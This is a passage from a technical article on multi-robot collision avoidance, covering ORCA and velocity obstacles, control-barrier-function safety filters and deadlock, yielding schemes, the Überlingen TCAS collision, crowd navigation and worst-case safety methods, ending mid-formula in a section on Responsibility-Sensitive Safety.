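The lines can contradict each other. Suppose A is standing still with a neighbour on each side, 3 m away between centres, and both are coming towards it at 1 m/s. The gap on each side is 2 m and the horizon is 2.5 seconds, so to avoid contact within the horizon, each neighbour's speed relative to A must fall to 0.8 m/s or less. That is a correction of 0.2 m/s for each neighbour, and A has to make half of each. One line therefore requires A to move right at 0.1 m/s or more, and the other requires it to move left at 0.1 m/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both. A could escape by stepping out from between its neighbours at about 0.35 m/s, but ORCA's constraints do not allow that.

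The methods have different fallbacks for this situation:

- With RVO, an agent may choose a forbidden velocity at a penalty. The penalty is a weight divided by the time until the collision, plus the distance from the preferred velocity. A larger weight makes the agent more cautious.
- With HRVO, an agent drops its farthest neighbour from the calculation and tries again, repeating this until some velocity is free.
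- With ORCA, an agent picks the velocity that breaks its most badly broken constraint by as little as possible. In the example, A stays where it is and misses both constraints by 0.1 m/s.

All three give the agent a sensible action, but the proof of safety no longer applies. Snape and colleagues measured how often agents using HRVO collide by simulating increasing numbers of them on a circle of fixed size. There were no collisions with 10 agents, 0.18 per time step with 100, 0.93 with 200, and about 15 with 1,000. They attribute the collisions to some agents having too little permitted space left.

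A designer can ensure that ORCA always leaves a permitted velocity by changing the reference velocity, from which the method measures u. The formula above uses the agents' current velocities, but it works with any pair of reference velocities that both agents know. London (2025) writes it in this more general form in *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC*.

The most cautious choice is zero for every agent. Agents that are not touching cannot collide if they all stand still, so stopping always satisfies every constraint. But each agent may then approach a neighbour no faster than half the gap between them divided by τ. In the head-on example, the gap is 9 m and τ is 10 seconds, so A and B may approach at only 0.45 m/s each. The limit shrinks with the gap, so they creep towards each other and never pass. In a dense crowd all the gaps are small, so every agent almost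 stops.

At the other extreme, each agent could use its preferred velocity as the reference. This lets agents keep moving in open space, but an agent's neighbours can't observe its preferred velocity. Preferred velocities are also much faster than agents can move in a crowd, so the constraints are more likely to conflict.

Using the current velocity as the reference is a compromise. Neighbours can measure it, and it falls towards zero as a crowd slows down. A permitted velocity is certain to exist when the reference velocities are zero, but may not exist before then, as in the example of A and its two neighbours.

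Even when the reference velocities are the robots' current velocities, perfect symmetry can leave robots stuck. When A and B first come within a 10-second horizon of each other, they are about 21 m apart, and the smallest change that postpones the collision is very slight braking. If they are exactly head-on and want to go straight, braking remains the smallest change at every later decision, so they approach ever more slowly, just as they do with a reference velocity of zero. A small random change to each robot's preferred velocity usually prevents this.

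Computing time is not the main obstacle in large crowds. In 2008, van den Berg and colleagues used RVO to update 1,000 agents more than 10 times a second on an ordinary two-core computer, fast enough for their quarter-second time step. Snape and colleagues needed 25.65 milliseconds per step for 1,000 agents using HRVO, less than the 33 milliseconds between camera images. For 100 agents, HRVO took 1.24 milliseconds and RVO took 0.83, so preventing dances made each step take about 50% longer. Gao and colleagues measured 2.4 to 3.4 milliseconds for one robot using ORCA among 10 to 30 obstacles. They used a general-purpose solver and note that some methods could run faster with a specialised one.

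### What the guarantee requires of the agents

Even when every agent has a permitted velocity, the reciprocal guarantee requires five assumptions instead of the single passive assumption about the other agent. The agents must follow the same rule, agree on how much of the avoidance each will do, decide at the same moment, sense each other accurately, and be able to change velocity instantly.

Requiring all agents to follow the same rule is more demanding than requiring each to have a good rule. SICNav is a planner that predicts how people will respond to a robot by assuming that they avoid collisions as ORCA does. When Gao and colleagues ran SICNav on every robot in the circle test, collisions occurred in groups of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Each robot predicted its neighbours' motion as if they were running ORCA, but they were all running SICNav. Gao and colleagues think this mismatch may have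 contributed to the failures, but they did not test its effect separately. SICNav's inventors had designed and tested it for one robot among people, where its assumption is more reasonable.

The agents' shares must add up to the whole necessary change. If A and B each believe that the other is responsible for three-quarters of it, together they make only half the change at their first decision. London proposes that each robot set its own share according to the speed, acceleration and distance of the nearest obstacle, and reports fewer collisions than with ordinary ORCA above a certain speed. But two identical robots in mirror-image positions would calculate the same share, so their shares would add up to one only if each were a half.

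The proofs also assume that both agents choose their new velocities based on the same pair of old ones. Suppose that A and B take turns. A changes by 0.1 m/s, and B then sees that only 0.1 m/s of the change is still needed and makes half of that. They continue to halve what remains, and A ends up making two-thirds of the total change, which is unfair to A but does little harm.

If two robots decide at the same time but see each other's velocity one decision late, both overcorrect. At the 10 m distance, each robot's velocity change goes from 0.1 m/s to 0.15, then 0.125, then 0.0875, and eventually settles at 0.1. The swings shrink by about 30% per decision, whereas robots using ordinary velocity obstacles with the same delay keep swinging at full size. Reciprocal avoidance still needs enough decisions before the robots meet for the swings to die down.

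Accurate sensing matters most when two robots are nearly head-on, because a tiny error can then change which side looks correct. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters* (Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues, 2014) tested this with two small drones that detected each other with onboard cameras. Human operators steered the drones straight at each other while ORCA corrected their courses. None of the 108 trials ended in a collision. The drones passed smoothly in 74 trials and had trouble settling on which side to pass in 28. In the other 6, one drone lost track of the other.

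Dances occurred in about a quarter of trials, which is a lot for a method whose proof rules them out. If the drones had approached exactly head-on with independent errors, they would have disagreed about which side to pass on half the time. Usually they made only one wrong move, because their measurements improved as they got closer. Conroy and colleagues argue that existing ways of allowing for sensor error cannot prevent dances unless the robots communicate or coordinate. None of the 108 trials ended in a collision, which is encouraging but still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

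The last premise, that agents can change velocity instantly, is false for every physical robot. Conroy and colleagues show that a robot can still approach a safe velocity quickly if it accelerates in proportion to the change it has left to make. The remaining change then shrinks exponentially, and treating each robot as slightly larger than it is allows for the difference that remains. Their drones never collided. But the calculation treats the cone as fixed while the robot adjusts, which is nearly true only when the robots are far apart. If they start adjusting late, the change they need can grow faster than they can make it.

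## Deadlock among agents that all stay safe

ORCA chooses a robot's velocity itself. Many robots already have a controller that drives them towards their goals, and engineers add a safety filter between that controller and the motors, which changes the intended action as little as possible to keep it within safe limits. The standard tool for building a safety filter is the control barrier function (CBF). It comes with a proof that the robots never collide, but the proof still holds if they stop permanently before reaching their goals.

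### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function h measures how much safety margin the robots have left. It is positive when they are safe and zero when they are about to become unsafe. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) uses h = d² − D², where d is the distance between two robots' centres and D is the smallest distance allowed. For A and B, the discs from the earlier examples, let D be 1.2 m, so their edges must stay at least 20 cm apart.

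The filter acts before h reaches zero. It requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number set by the designer. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. The fastest decline this allows is exponential decay, which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. So robots that start far enough apart stay far enough apart.

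How fast h shrinks depends on both robots, so Grover and colleagues give each of them half of the limit. If û is the velocity that A's controller asks for, and n is the direction from A to B, A's filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise |u − û|², subject to u · n ≤ γh / (4d)

The quantity u · n is A's speed towards B. B solves the same problem with the roles swapped, and the two limits add up to the limit on their closing speed, much as ORCA's two half-planes do. Each extra neighbour adds a constraint, but the problem stays quick to solve because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear.

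Sánchez Roncero and colleagues use an h that also subtracts the distance needed to brake. Their filter sets accelerations, so it does not need ORCA's assumption that robots can change velocity instantly. It does require all agents to try to avoid collisions, which is close to the reciprocal assumption.

### Two robots stop face to face

Suppose that A and B start 10 m apart and head straight for each other at 1 m/s, each with its goal far behind the other, and that γ is 1 per second. At first each may approach at up to 2.5 m/s, so the filters do not slow them. When the centres are 4.3 m apart, the limit has fallen to 1 m/s and both robots begin to brake. At 2 m, each may move at only 0.32 m/s. Ten seconds after the start, they are within 6 mm of the minimum distance and moving forward at only about 3 mm/s, so in practice they have stopped.

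Neither robot steers around the other, because the controllers command no sideways motion and the filters add none. Each filter restricts only its robot's velocity toward the other robot, and has kept its robot within its limit with the smallest change possible.

Grover and colleagues prove that two robots on the line between their goals, each blocking the other's way, always deadlock, however fast each tries to reach its goal. The robot trying to go faster usually reaches its limit first and slows down, the other continues until it reaches its own limit, and then both limits fall to zero together. Making the robots different therefore prevents deadlock only if the difference makes at least one of them move sideways or back off.

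The same thing can happen at a crossing. Let A travel east and B north, each starting 5 m before the point where their paths cross and aiming for a goal 5 m beyond it. When they get close, each filter removes the part of the velocity that points at the other robot. The remaining velocity points north-east for both, so they drift that way side by side. They stop about 3.5 m from the crossing point, on the line between their goals, each blocking the other.

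On an open floor, both of these standstills depend on perfect symmetry. If A and B face each other at the minimum distance but are misaligned by a tenth of a degree, their velocities have a tiny sideways part that the filters do not change. This moves the robots slightly around each other, which makes the sideways part larger, and they are past each other in about four seconds. Grover and colleagues could not produce the two-robot deadlock with real wheeled robots because sensor noise spoiled the alignment, so they had to start the robots in a simulated deadlock.

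### A balance of forces

Three real robots got stuck in Grover and colleagues' laboratory, and someone had to free them by hand. In a deadlock, the pull of a robot's goal exactly balances the push from the robots at the minimum distance from it. In their analysis, each of these neighbours acts like a spring that can push but not pull, with whatever stiffness is needed to hold the robot still.

A single neighbour pushes a robot in only one direction, so it can balance the pull of the robot's goal only if the goal is exactly behind the neighbour. Two neighbours together can balance pulls from a range of directions. If three robots stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, two of them can hold the third still whenever its goal lies anywhere in the 60-degree angle between them, so an alignment error of a few degrees no longer breaks the deadlock.

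A doorway can have the same effect with only two robots because the door post acts as the other neighbour. A robot trying to pass between the post and another robot is blocked over a range of directions. Larger groups can also get stuck in many more ways. Grover and colleagues counted one arrangement of contacts for two robots, four for three robots and 18 for four robots. *FORMULA* (2026) describes a simulation in which four robots keeping a formation could stall in front of a crossing unless the designers added a separate routine for resolving deadlocks.

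Grover and colleagues' own way out has three phases:

1. The robots use the ordinary filter until their commanded speeds are close to zero while they are still far from their goals. They treat this as a deadlock.
2. They rotate round each other at exactly the minimum distance, keeping the midpoint between them still, until they have swapped places.
3. They switch to their ordinary controllers and drive to their goals, which now lie in directions that take them apart.

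Grover and colleagues prove that two or three robots that do this stay safe, do not get stuck again and reach their goals. But the robots have to start the rotation together and turn the same way, so each still relies on the others. They also need enough space. A and B would sweep out a circle 2.2 m across, so they could not do this in a narrow corridor. For three robots, the manoeuvre covers only the triangular arrangement, which was the only one that occurred in the tests.

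Grover and colleagues reject the simpler approach of giving each robot a small random push to break the deadlock, because the push itself may be unsafe and because the filter that caused the deadlock then resumes control and may cause another.

### Why promises to move do not add up

A and B each rely on a promise from the other. This doesn't threaten safety, but it can prevent progress, for a reason computer scientists worked out for programs. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) studies components that each guarantee something as long as their surroundings satisfy an assumption. If each component's guarantee is the other's assumption, the argument appears circular, and the paper examines when it is still sound.

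Their example has two small programs. One controls a number c and repeatedly sets it equal to d, while the other controls d and repeatedly sets it equal to c. Both numbers start at 0.

Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed to keep its number at 0 as long as the other's number has stayed at 0. Together, these guarantees ensure that both numbers stay at 0 forever. The first program to change its number would violate its guarantee, because the other's number would have stayed at 0 until then. The proof therefore proceeds one step at a time from the start.

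Now suppose that each program promises that its number will eventually become 1 if the other's does. These promises are also true, because each program copies the other. But both numbers stay at 0 forever. The proof by steps fails because no single step breaks a promise to do something eventually. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

A and B's filters provide guarantees of the first type. Each robot keeps to its half of the limit as long as the other has kept to its own, and the two guarantees together rule out a collision. A guarantee that a robot will go through a doorway once the other has gone is of the second type. Both robots can satisfy this guarantee while standing on either side of an empty doorway. To get them moving, at least one has to guarantee that it will move without waiting for the other.

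### Deciding who goes first

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) reviews the common ways to guarantee that robots won't deadlock at doorways, hallways and crossings.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A ranking settles who goes first | Low-ranked agents wait even when they could have gone first | Everyone knows the ranking, and the leader keeps moving |
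| First come, first served | The order of arrival settles it | Long waits when several agents arrive together | Everyone agrees on who arrived first |
| Common turning direction | Everyone turns right, or rotates clockwise | A detour, and many such rules fail for more than three agents | There is room to turn, and everyone uses the same rule |
| Random perturbation | Each agent adds a small random movement | Longer paths, and the deadlock may return | The random movements differ and are themselves safe |
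| Yielding built into the filter | The optimisation favours one agent | A larger safety margin, and usually shared information | The agents carry out the actions the filter chooses |

Chandra and colleagues observe that people rarely need to stop at a doorway, because one person slows down just enough for the other to go through first. Their method imitates this by adjusting robots' speeds before a deadlock forms, and they tested it on small racing cars, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. If two robots have exactly the same speed, the method cannot rank them, so a central auction decides which goes first. Such ties should be rare for physical robots, but two copies of the same agent in a simulation would naturally start at the same speed.

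*LiveNet* (2024) presents a filter with a similar rule. Each robot calculates when it and the other robot would reach the point where their paths cross, and the one that would arrive later gives way. The calculation assumes that the other robot keeps its heading and speed, so the part of the system meant to ensure progress also assumes that other agents will not react. If two robots would arrive at nearly the same time, small measurement errors can lead each to calculate that it would arrive later, and both give way.

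Road traffic relies on lanes and rights of way, which work only while cars follow them. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, an article for the trade news site EVwire, Alvarez (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi turned right into the wrong lane in November 2026 and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos. This single report does not establish what either company's software was waiting for. It does illustrate a difficulty with all the remedies in the table, since a car with another in front and another behind cannot end the standoff by its own choice.

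Another approach is to have each filter calculate actions for all the agents instead of only its own. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) compared the two approaches in random simulations. Agents made poorer progress when each filter chose only its own agent's action. In the most successful method without communication, each agent calculated actions for everyone and corrected them based on what it observed the others doing. This method performed as well as a central controller commanding all the agents.

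### Yielding inside the filter

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a central controller whose optimisation also decides which robots yield. Their robots drive along straight corridors that cross, and can speed up or slow down but not steer. No two robots may be inside a disc around the crossing at the same time. The disc's radius is the shortest of the robots' stopping distances plus a safety margin, so it grows and shrinks with their speeds.

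At each moment, the controller chooses all the robots' accelerations together. It tries to stay close to what their own controllers ask for, but it also adds a cost that depends on who should yield. For two robots, the important part of this cost is

b(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the accelerations, b is the strongest possible braking (a negative number), and q₁₂ and q₂₁ are preferences set by the designer. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield. This works even when the robots are too far apart for the safety constraint to matter, so one of them can start to make way early.

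Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots cannot all stop permanently before the crossing if each robot's own controller commands it to accelerate whenever all of them are standing still, and if all the others are set to yield to one particular robot. The best solution then always makes at least one robot accelerate. Two robots that each yield to the other have no such unconditional guarantee of movement. The proof counts a standstill as deadlock only if no robot has yet cleared the crossing, so with three or more robots it does not cover a standstill among those left behind.

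In the simulations, two robots with a radius of 1 m started from rest, each 30 m from the crossing, and aimed for 3 m/s. With q₁₂ = 2 and q₂₁ = 1, robot 1 went first. When Rostomyan and colleagues swapped the two numbers, robot 2 went first. Both runs were symmetrical apart from these preferences, and neither ended in a collision or deadlock. Giving the yielding cost more weight made the second robot hold back from the start, which put more distance between the robots but lengthened its journey.

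The preferences allow the crossing order to change. In another simulation, robot 1 was due to go first but failed 10 m before the crossing and made an emergency stop. Robot 2, which had been yielding, crossed first. Under a strict priority rule, robot 2 would have kept waiting for robot 1, which could no longer move. If robot 1 instead breaks down inside the unsafe disc, robot 2 stops at the disc's edge, where it is safe but stuck.

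A robot with limited brakes cannot always keep h from shrinking too fast, so the optimisation is allowed to exceed that limit at a penalty. Rostomyan and colleagues show that even a very large penalty cannot reduce the excess to zero, and they compensate with a wider safety margin. They used 4 m, although just over 1.4 m is enough to keep two stationary robots of this size from touching when the corridors cross at right angles. They also designed the controller for braking at only 30% of full strength. As a result, the disc extended 8.4 m from the centre of the crossing at top speed.

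The calculation took 1.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop, which is fast enough for two robots, but the simulations involved only two. The method also depends on one computer that knows the position and speed of every robot and can command them all. That is reasonable in a warehouse with a single operator but not on a public street.

### Making indecision unstable

In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) present a method that uses no central computer, communication or priorities. They point out that with purely local control, a deadlock can be stable, meaning that small disturbances die away and the robots stay stuck. Their method is designed to make every deadlock unstable, just as the face-to-face standstill of A and B is unstable on an open floor.

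Each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. It has an internal decision value z, which makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative. In simplified notation, z changes according to

τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(a·e)

The first term on the right pulls z back towards zero. In the second term, e is the evidence about who should go first, which the robot calculates from its neighbours' positions and velocities. It is positive if the robot is due to reach the crossing earlier and negative if later, and its magnitude grows as a collision becomes more likely. The factor a, called attention, sets how strongly the robot responds to this evidence, and τ and ρ set how quickly z changes and fades.

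If all the robots are due to arrive at the same time, e is zero, z stays at zero, and no robot gives way. But if one robot is a centimetre ahead, it speeds up slightly and the other slows down slightly, which increases the difference between their arrival times. That strengthens the evidence for both of them, and the difference grows further. Sinhmar and colleagues show that indecision becomes unstable when aλ exceeds ρ, where λ measures how strongly the robots' decisions change the evidence. They tune the method so that this happens whenever a conflict becomes dangerous. The robots react to each other, like two people who keep stepping into each other's way in a corridor, but each reaction reinforces the difference between them instead of cancelling it.

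Once an order has formed, it lasts until the robots have cleared the crossing. Then z returns to zero and the robots resume their normal speeds. The proof shows that any finite number of robots will keep the required distance and resolve every conflict in finite time.

Sinhmar and colleagues tested the method in 50 random scenarios for each of five group sizes, from 4 to 32 simulated car-like robots. In all 250 runs, every robot reached its goal and stayed at least 0.7 m from the others. None of the competing methods, which included ORCA and two versions of the CBF filter, achieved the same result. The robots took longer to arrive as the groups grew.

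The table illustrates the difference in two crowded scenarios with 15 robots. It shows how many pairs came closer than 0.7 m.

| Method | Robots swapping places across a circle | Two crossing streams |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhmar and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 |
| LivePoint, a filter designed to prevent deadlock | 6 | 15 |
| ORCA | 9 | 20 |
| CBF filter without a central computer | 16 | 41 |

The failures of ORCA and the CBF filter do not contradict their proofs, because the proofs apply only while a robot has a permitted action left. The random scenarios also suited the new method, because no two paths crossed at less than 70 degrees. Shallower crossings are harder for it because the robots share a longer stretch of road.

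Sinhmar and colleagues then had six real robots cross a room at 0.2 m/s without communicating, although a camera system gave them their positions. They ran one of the layouts twice, with starting positions that differed by at most 2.5 cm. Robot 2 went through first in one run and last in the other. All the robots got through both times, but nobody could have predicted the order, which may matter if one is carrying something urgent.

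The guarantee excludes head-on meetings, where changing speed cannot help because both robots need the same stretch of path. So the method does not solve the simplest deadlock, between A and B, and a separate planner must find a new route. The robots must also detect one another early enough to settle on an order before they reach the crossing. The process needs some small asymmetry to start, which real sensors and motors reliably supply. Every robot also has to use the method. Sinhmar and colleagues leave crowds that include other kinds of agents, or uncooperative ones, to future work.

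## When the other agent does not do its share

Every reciprocal method relies on the other agent to make part of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. Suppose that A follows ORCA, and B is 10 m away, coming straight at A, and never reacts. Avoiding a collision takes a change of 0.2 m/s. A makes half of it and leaves the rest to B. At A's next decision, they are still on a collision course, so A makes half of the change still needed.

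If the cone of dangerous velocities stayed the same, the shortfall would halve with each decision, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05 m/s and so on. Conroy and colleagues derive this halving for a robot that decides so often that the cone has no time to change. With a quarter of a second between decisions, the cone widens as the robots approach, and the shortfall shrinks slightly more slowly, from 0.2 to 0.105 to 0.056 m/s.

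The robots' centres need to pass 1 m apart. On their original courses, the centres would meet exactly. After A's first turn they would pass 0.5 m apart, after its second 0.75 m, and after its third 0.875 m. A has time for about 18 decisions before the robots meet, and by then the passing distance is only a few thousandths of a millimetre short of 1 m.

So A ends up doing nearly all the avoiding, slightly late. ORCA's proof does not cover this case, because A never quite reaches a safe velocity. Conroy and colleagues enlarge the radius slightly to compensate for slow acceleration. This usually works here too, and in this example an extra millimetre would be enough after ten decisions.

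However, A needs time to make enough decisions. If a blind corner hides B until it is 2 m away, A has time for only three. The robots collide because A's course after the third decision is still about 13 cm too close. If A had taken full responsibility from the start and could turn instantly, one decision would have been enough.

In the six trials where one drone lost track of the other, Conroy and colleagues saw it fly straight on while the other drone went round it. They also flew a drone at a hovering one that was not tracking it, and the moving drone again went round. These results support the calculation, but six trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 39%.

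The robots in *NH-TTC* use a similar half-step when they avoid each other, and the paper states that a robot will still reach a safe course within a few steps if the other does not react. The paper's large test with obstacles that do not react leaves this claim unchecked, because the robot in that test took full responsibility for avoiding collisions. It moved among 40 obstacles travelling in straight lines, and 98.7% to 99.9% of frames were free of collisions, depending on the type of robot and the computing time. Some collisions were unavoidable because the obstacles could box the robot in.

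People are harder to classify because they react, but not by a fixed rule. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues describe trying RVO on a robot in a university cafeteria and abandoning it. The robot sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. They attribute this to noisy tracking, and add that people do not choose their velocities the way RVO assumes.

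### The collision over Überlingen

Two agents can avoid guessing each other's share by agreeing on a plan. Airliners do this with the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft are on course to come too close, their TCAS units exchange messages and issue complementary advice, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This rules out a reciprocal dance, in which both keep dodging the same way, provided both crews follow the advice.

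On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within seven seconds, according to the aviation journalist Learmount. TCAS then advised them to climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and the controller's repeated instruction may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later advisory to climb faster.

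The 757's crew had immediately followed their own advisory to descend. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757 died.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan depended on the 757 staying level, and the TCAS plan depended on the Tupolev climbing. The 757's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided.

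In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, criticised the Swiss company responsible for air traffic control, but they also found that international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. Regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators wrote that the only procedure TCAS allows for after an advisory is to follow it.

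The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even when a controller contradicts it, which makes the reciprocal assumption more likely to be true. The TCAS version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but not reliably when both were descending close to the same height. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, checks whether each aircraft is responding to its advisory. If one is not, the system can reverse both advisories, which at Überlingen could have meant telling the 757 to climb. Europe made this version compulsory for airliners from December 2015.

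The new software no longer requires both crews to follow the first advisory. But there must be enough time for a reversal, and the crew that ignored the first advisory must either keep going the same way or follow the new one. If that crew starts to follow the first advisory just as the system reverses it, the two aircraft may again move in the same direction.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

A designer who does not trust others to cooperate can have the robot avoid everyone by itself. But in a crowd, once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

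Poor prediction is one cause, because the further ahead a robot predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas cover every gap. Researchers therefore tried to build better models of how individuals walk, or capped the uncertainty.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting people's paths is not enough. When people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, the robot finds no gap, however accurate its predictions are. It has to go all the way round them, although they would have moved apart to let it through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that even perfect prediction of individuals does not keep a robot from freezing.

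"Perfect" here means that the robot knows exactly where people would walk if it had no effect on them. Their actual paths depend on what the robot does, so no forecast made before the robot chooses its path can be right for every choice.

The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman and Krause's method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts from a probability distribution over each person's possible paths and treats the robot as another member of the crowd. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of agents at each moment:

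1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. The factor is nearly 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. A combination in which two people move slightly apart and the robot passes between them can now be more probable than one in which the robot squeezes along the wall.

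### What joint prediction achieved in a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested this at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Their robot had to travel 6 m through unscripted crowds, though signs at the doors warned people about the robot. Customers hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected data on 488.

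An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

| How the robot predicted people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Jointly, with one destination per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Jointly, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 21 (19%) |

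The planner that predicted people separately often crept along the walls to keep away from everyone, rather than freezing in place. This excessive caution about people made the robot less safe, because it could not steer accurately enough to move safely along a wall.

The threefold difference between the top and bottom rows overstates the benefit, because the planners faced different crowds. The four most crowded bands on the researchers' chart contain 46% of the runs with separate prediction, but only 19% of those with joint prediction and several destinations. If the joint planner had faced the same mix of crowds as the separate planner and kept its unsafe rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the separate planner's rate.

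A simpler planner only moved straight towards the goal, at the highest speed it predicted would be safe. It was always safe by design, but it stopped moving altogether when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering by sight also had no unsafe runs, and they did better than every automatic planner at all densities. The later journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports that joint prediction with several destinations performed comparably with human operators at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre.

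Joint prediction assumes that people will make room roughly as the model predicts. Trautman and colleagues assume that the prediction correctly describes behaviour, but write that "presumably, this is untrue". Recalculating at every step corrects small errors only if there is time to change course.

The calculation also becomes difficult in a large crowd. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that methods which sample joint paths need a number of samples that grows as 2²ⁿᵀ for n agents and T time steps. With five agents and ten steps, that is about 10³⁰. He proposes a method whose computation grows as 2ⁿ, which is 32 for five agents. In the cafeteria, the robot considered only the five people most likely to collide with it.

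### Preparing for the worst

Worst-case methods calculate another agent's reachable set, which contains every position it could get to by a given time, and keep the ego agent out of that set. They do not try to predict what the other agent will do.

Suppose that A travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², and that a person can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. A needs one second and half a metre to stop, and the person can cover 2 m in that second. If each has a radius of half a metre, A is guaranteed to stop before contact only if their centres are at least 3.5 m apart. At the density where the simple cafeteria planner stopped, a circle of that radius around A would hold about 21 people. Even with enough room, A is guaranteed only to be standing still if somebody runs into it.

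A less cautious calculation assumes the ego agent can keep responding. It treats the encounter as a game and finds the positions from which the other agent could force a collision whatever the ego agent did. This allows more movement, but it takes a lot of computation when the agents have complicated motion or there are many of them.

*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) builds a worst-case assumption about other aircraft into a control barrier function. Its safety margin is the adversarial time-to-collision, the shortest time in which another aircraft, limited only by its speed and acceleration, could hit the ego aircraft if the ego aircraft held its velocity. A filter keeps this time above a threshold by requiring the ego aircraft's action, at every moment, to make up for the most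 harm that the other aircraft and random disturbances could do.

The researchers prove that the margin never runs out, whatever the pursuers do, as long as the filter can always find an action that meets this condition. Their calculation of the time is cautious because it treats the ego aircraft as passive, while a real aircraft can dodge. But an aircraft with limited acceleration may have no such action, and they leave open when this happens.

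The simulations replaced the exact worst case with a neural network that estimates how quickly a pursuer using one particular strategy would arrive. The paper states that the proof does not cover this version. Eight aircraft flew between waypoints for 50,000 simulated seconds, either with no pursuers or with three trying to hit them.

| Pursuers | Collisions per 100 s, distance-based filter | Collisions per 100 s, time-based filter | Waypoints per aircraft per 100 s, distance-based filter | Waypoints per aircraft per 100 s, time-based filter |
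|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| 10% slower than the aircraft | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| 50% faster than the aircraft | 5.08 | 2.54 | 0.66 | 1.27 |

With no pursuers and no filter, the aircraft reached 2.19 waypoints per 100 seconds. The time-based filter, which guards against a possible attack, reduced that rate by only about 9%. It could ignore a nearby aircraft that was in no position to turn and hit, whereas the distance-based filter reacted to any aircraft that was close. Worst-case reasoning is therefore not always more restrictive than ordinary caution. Against faster pursuers, however, there was still a collision about every 40 seconds with the time-based filter.

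A later paper, *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026), gives an upper limit on the probability of a collision when motion is partly random. The limit is the sum of the risks for every pair of aircraft. Eight aircraft form 28 pairs, so a 1% risk for each pair gives a limit of 28% for the whole group. An emergency manoeuvre that succeeds 90% of the time would reduce the limit to 2.8%. But both aircraft in a pair switch to their emergency manoeuvres, and the paper notes that these often need agreement in advance, so the emergency plan again relies on the reciprocal assumption that each aircraft will do its share.

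### What a driver may be expected to do

Worst-case guarantees are impractical on a busy road, where the next car could swerve into yours at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a compromise called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes that other drivers may behave badly, but only within stated limits.

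The rule for following another car shows how this works. The rear car must leave a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

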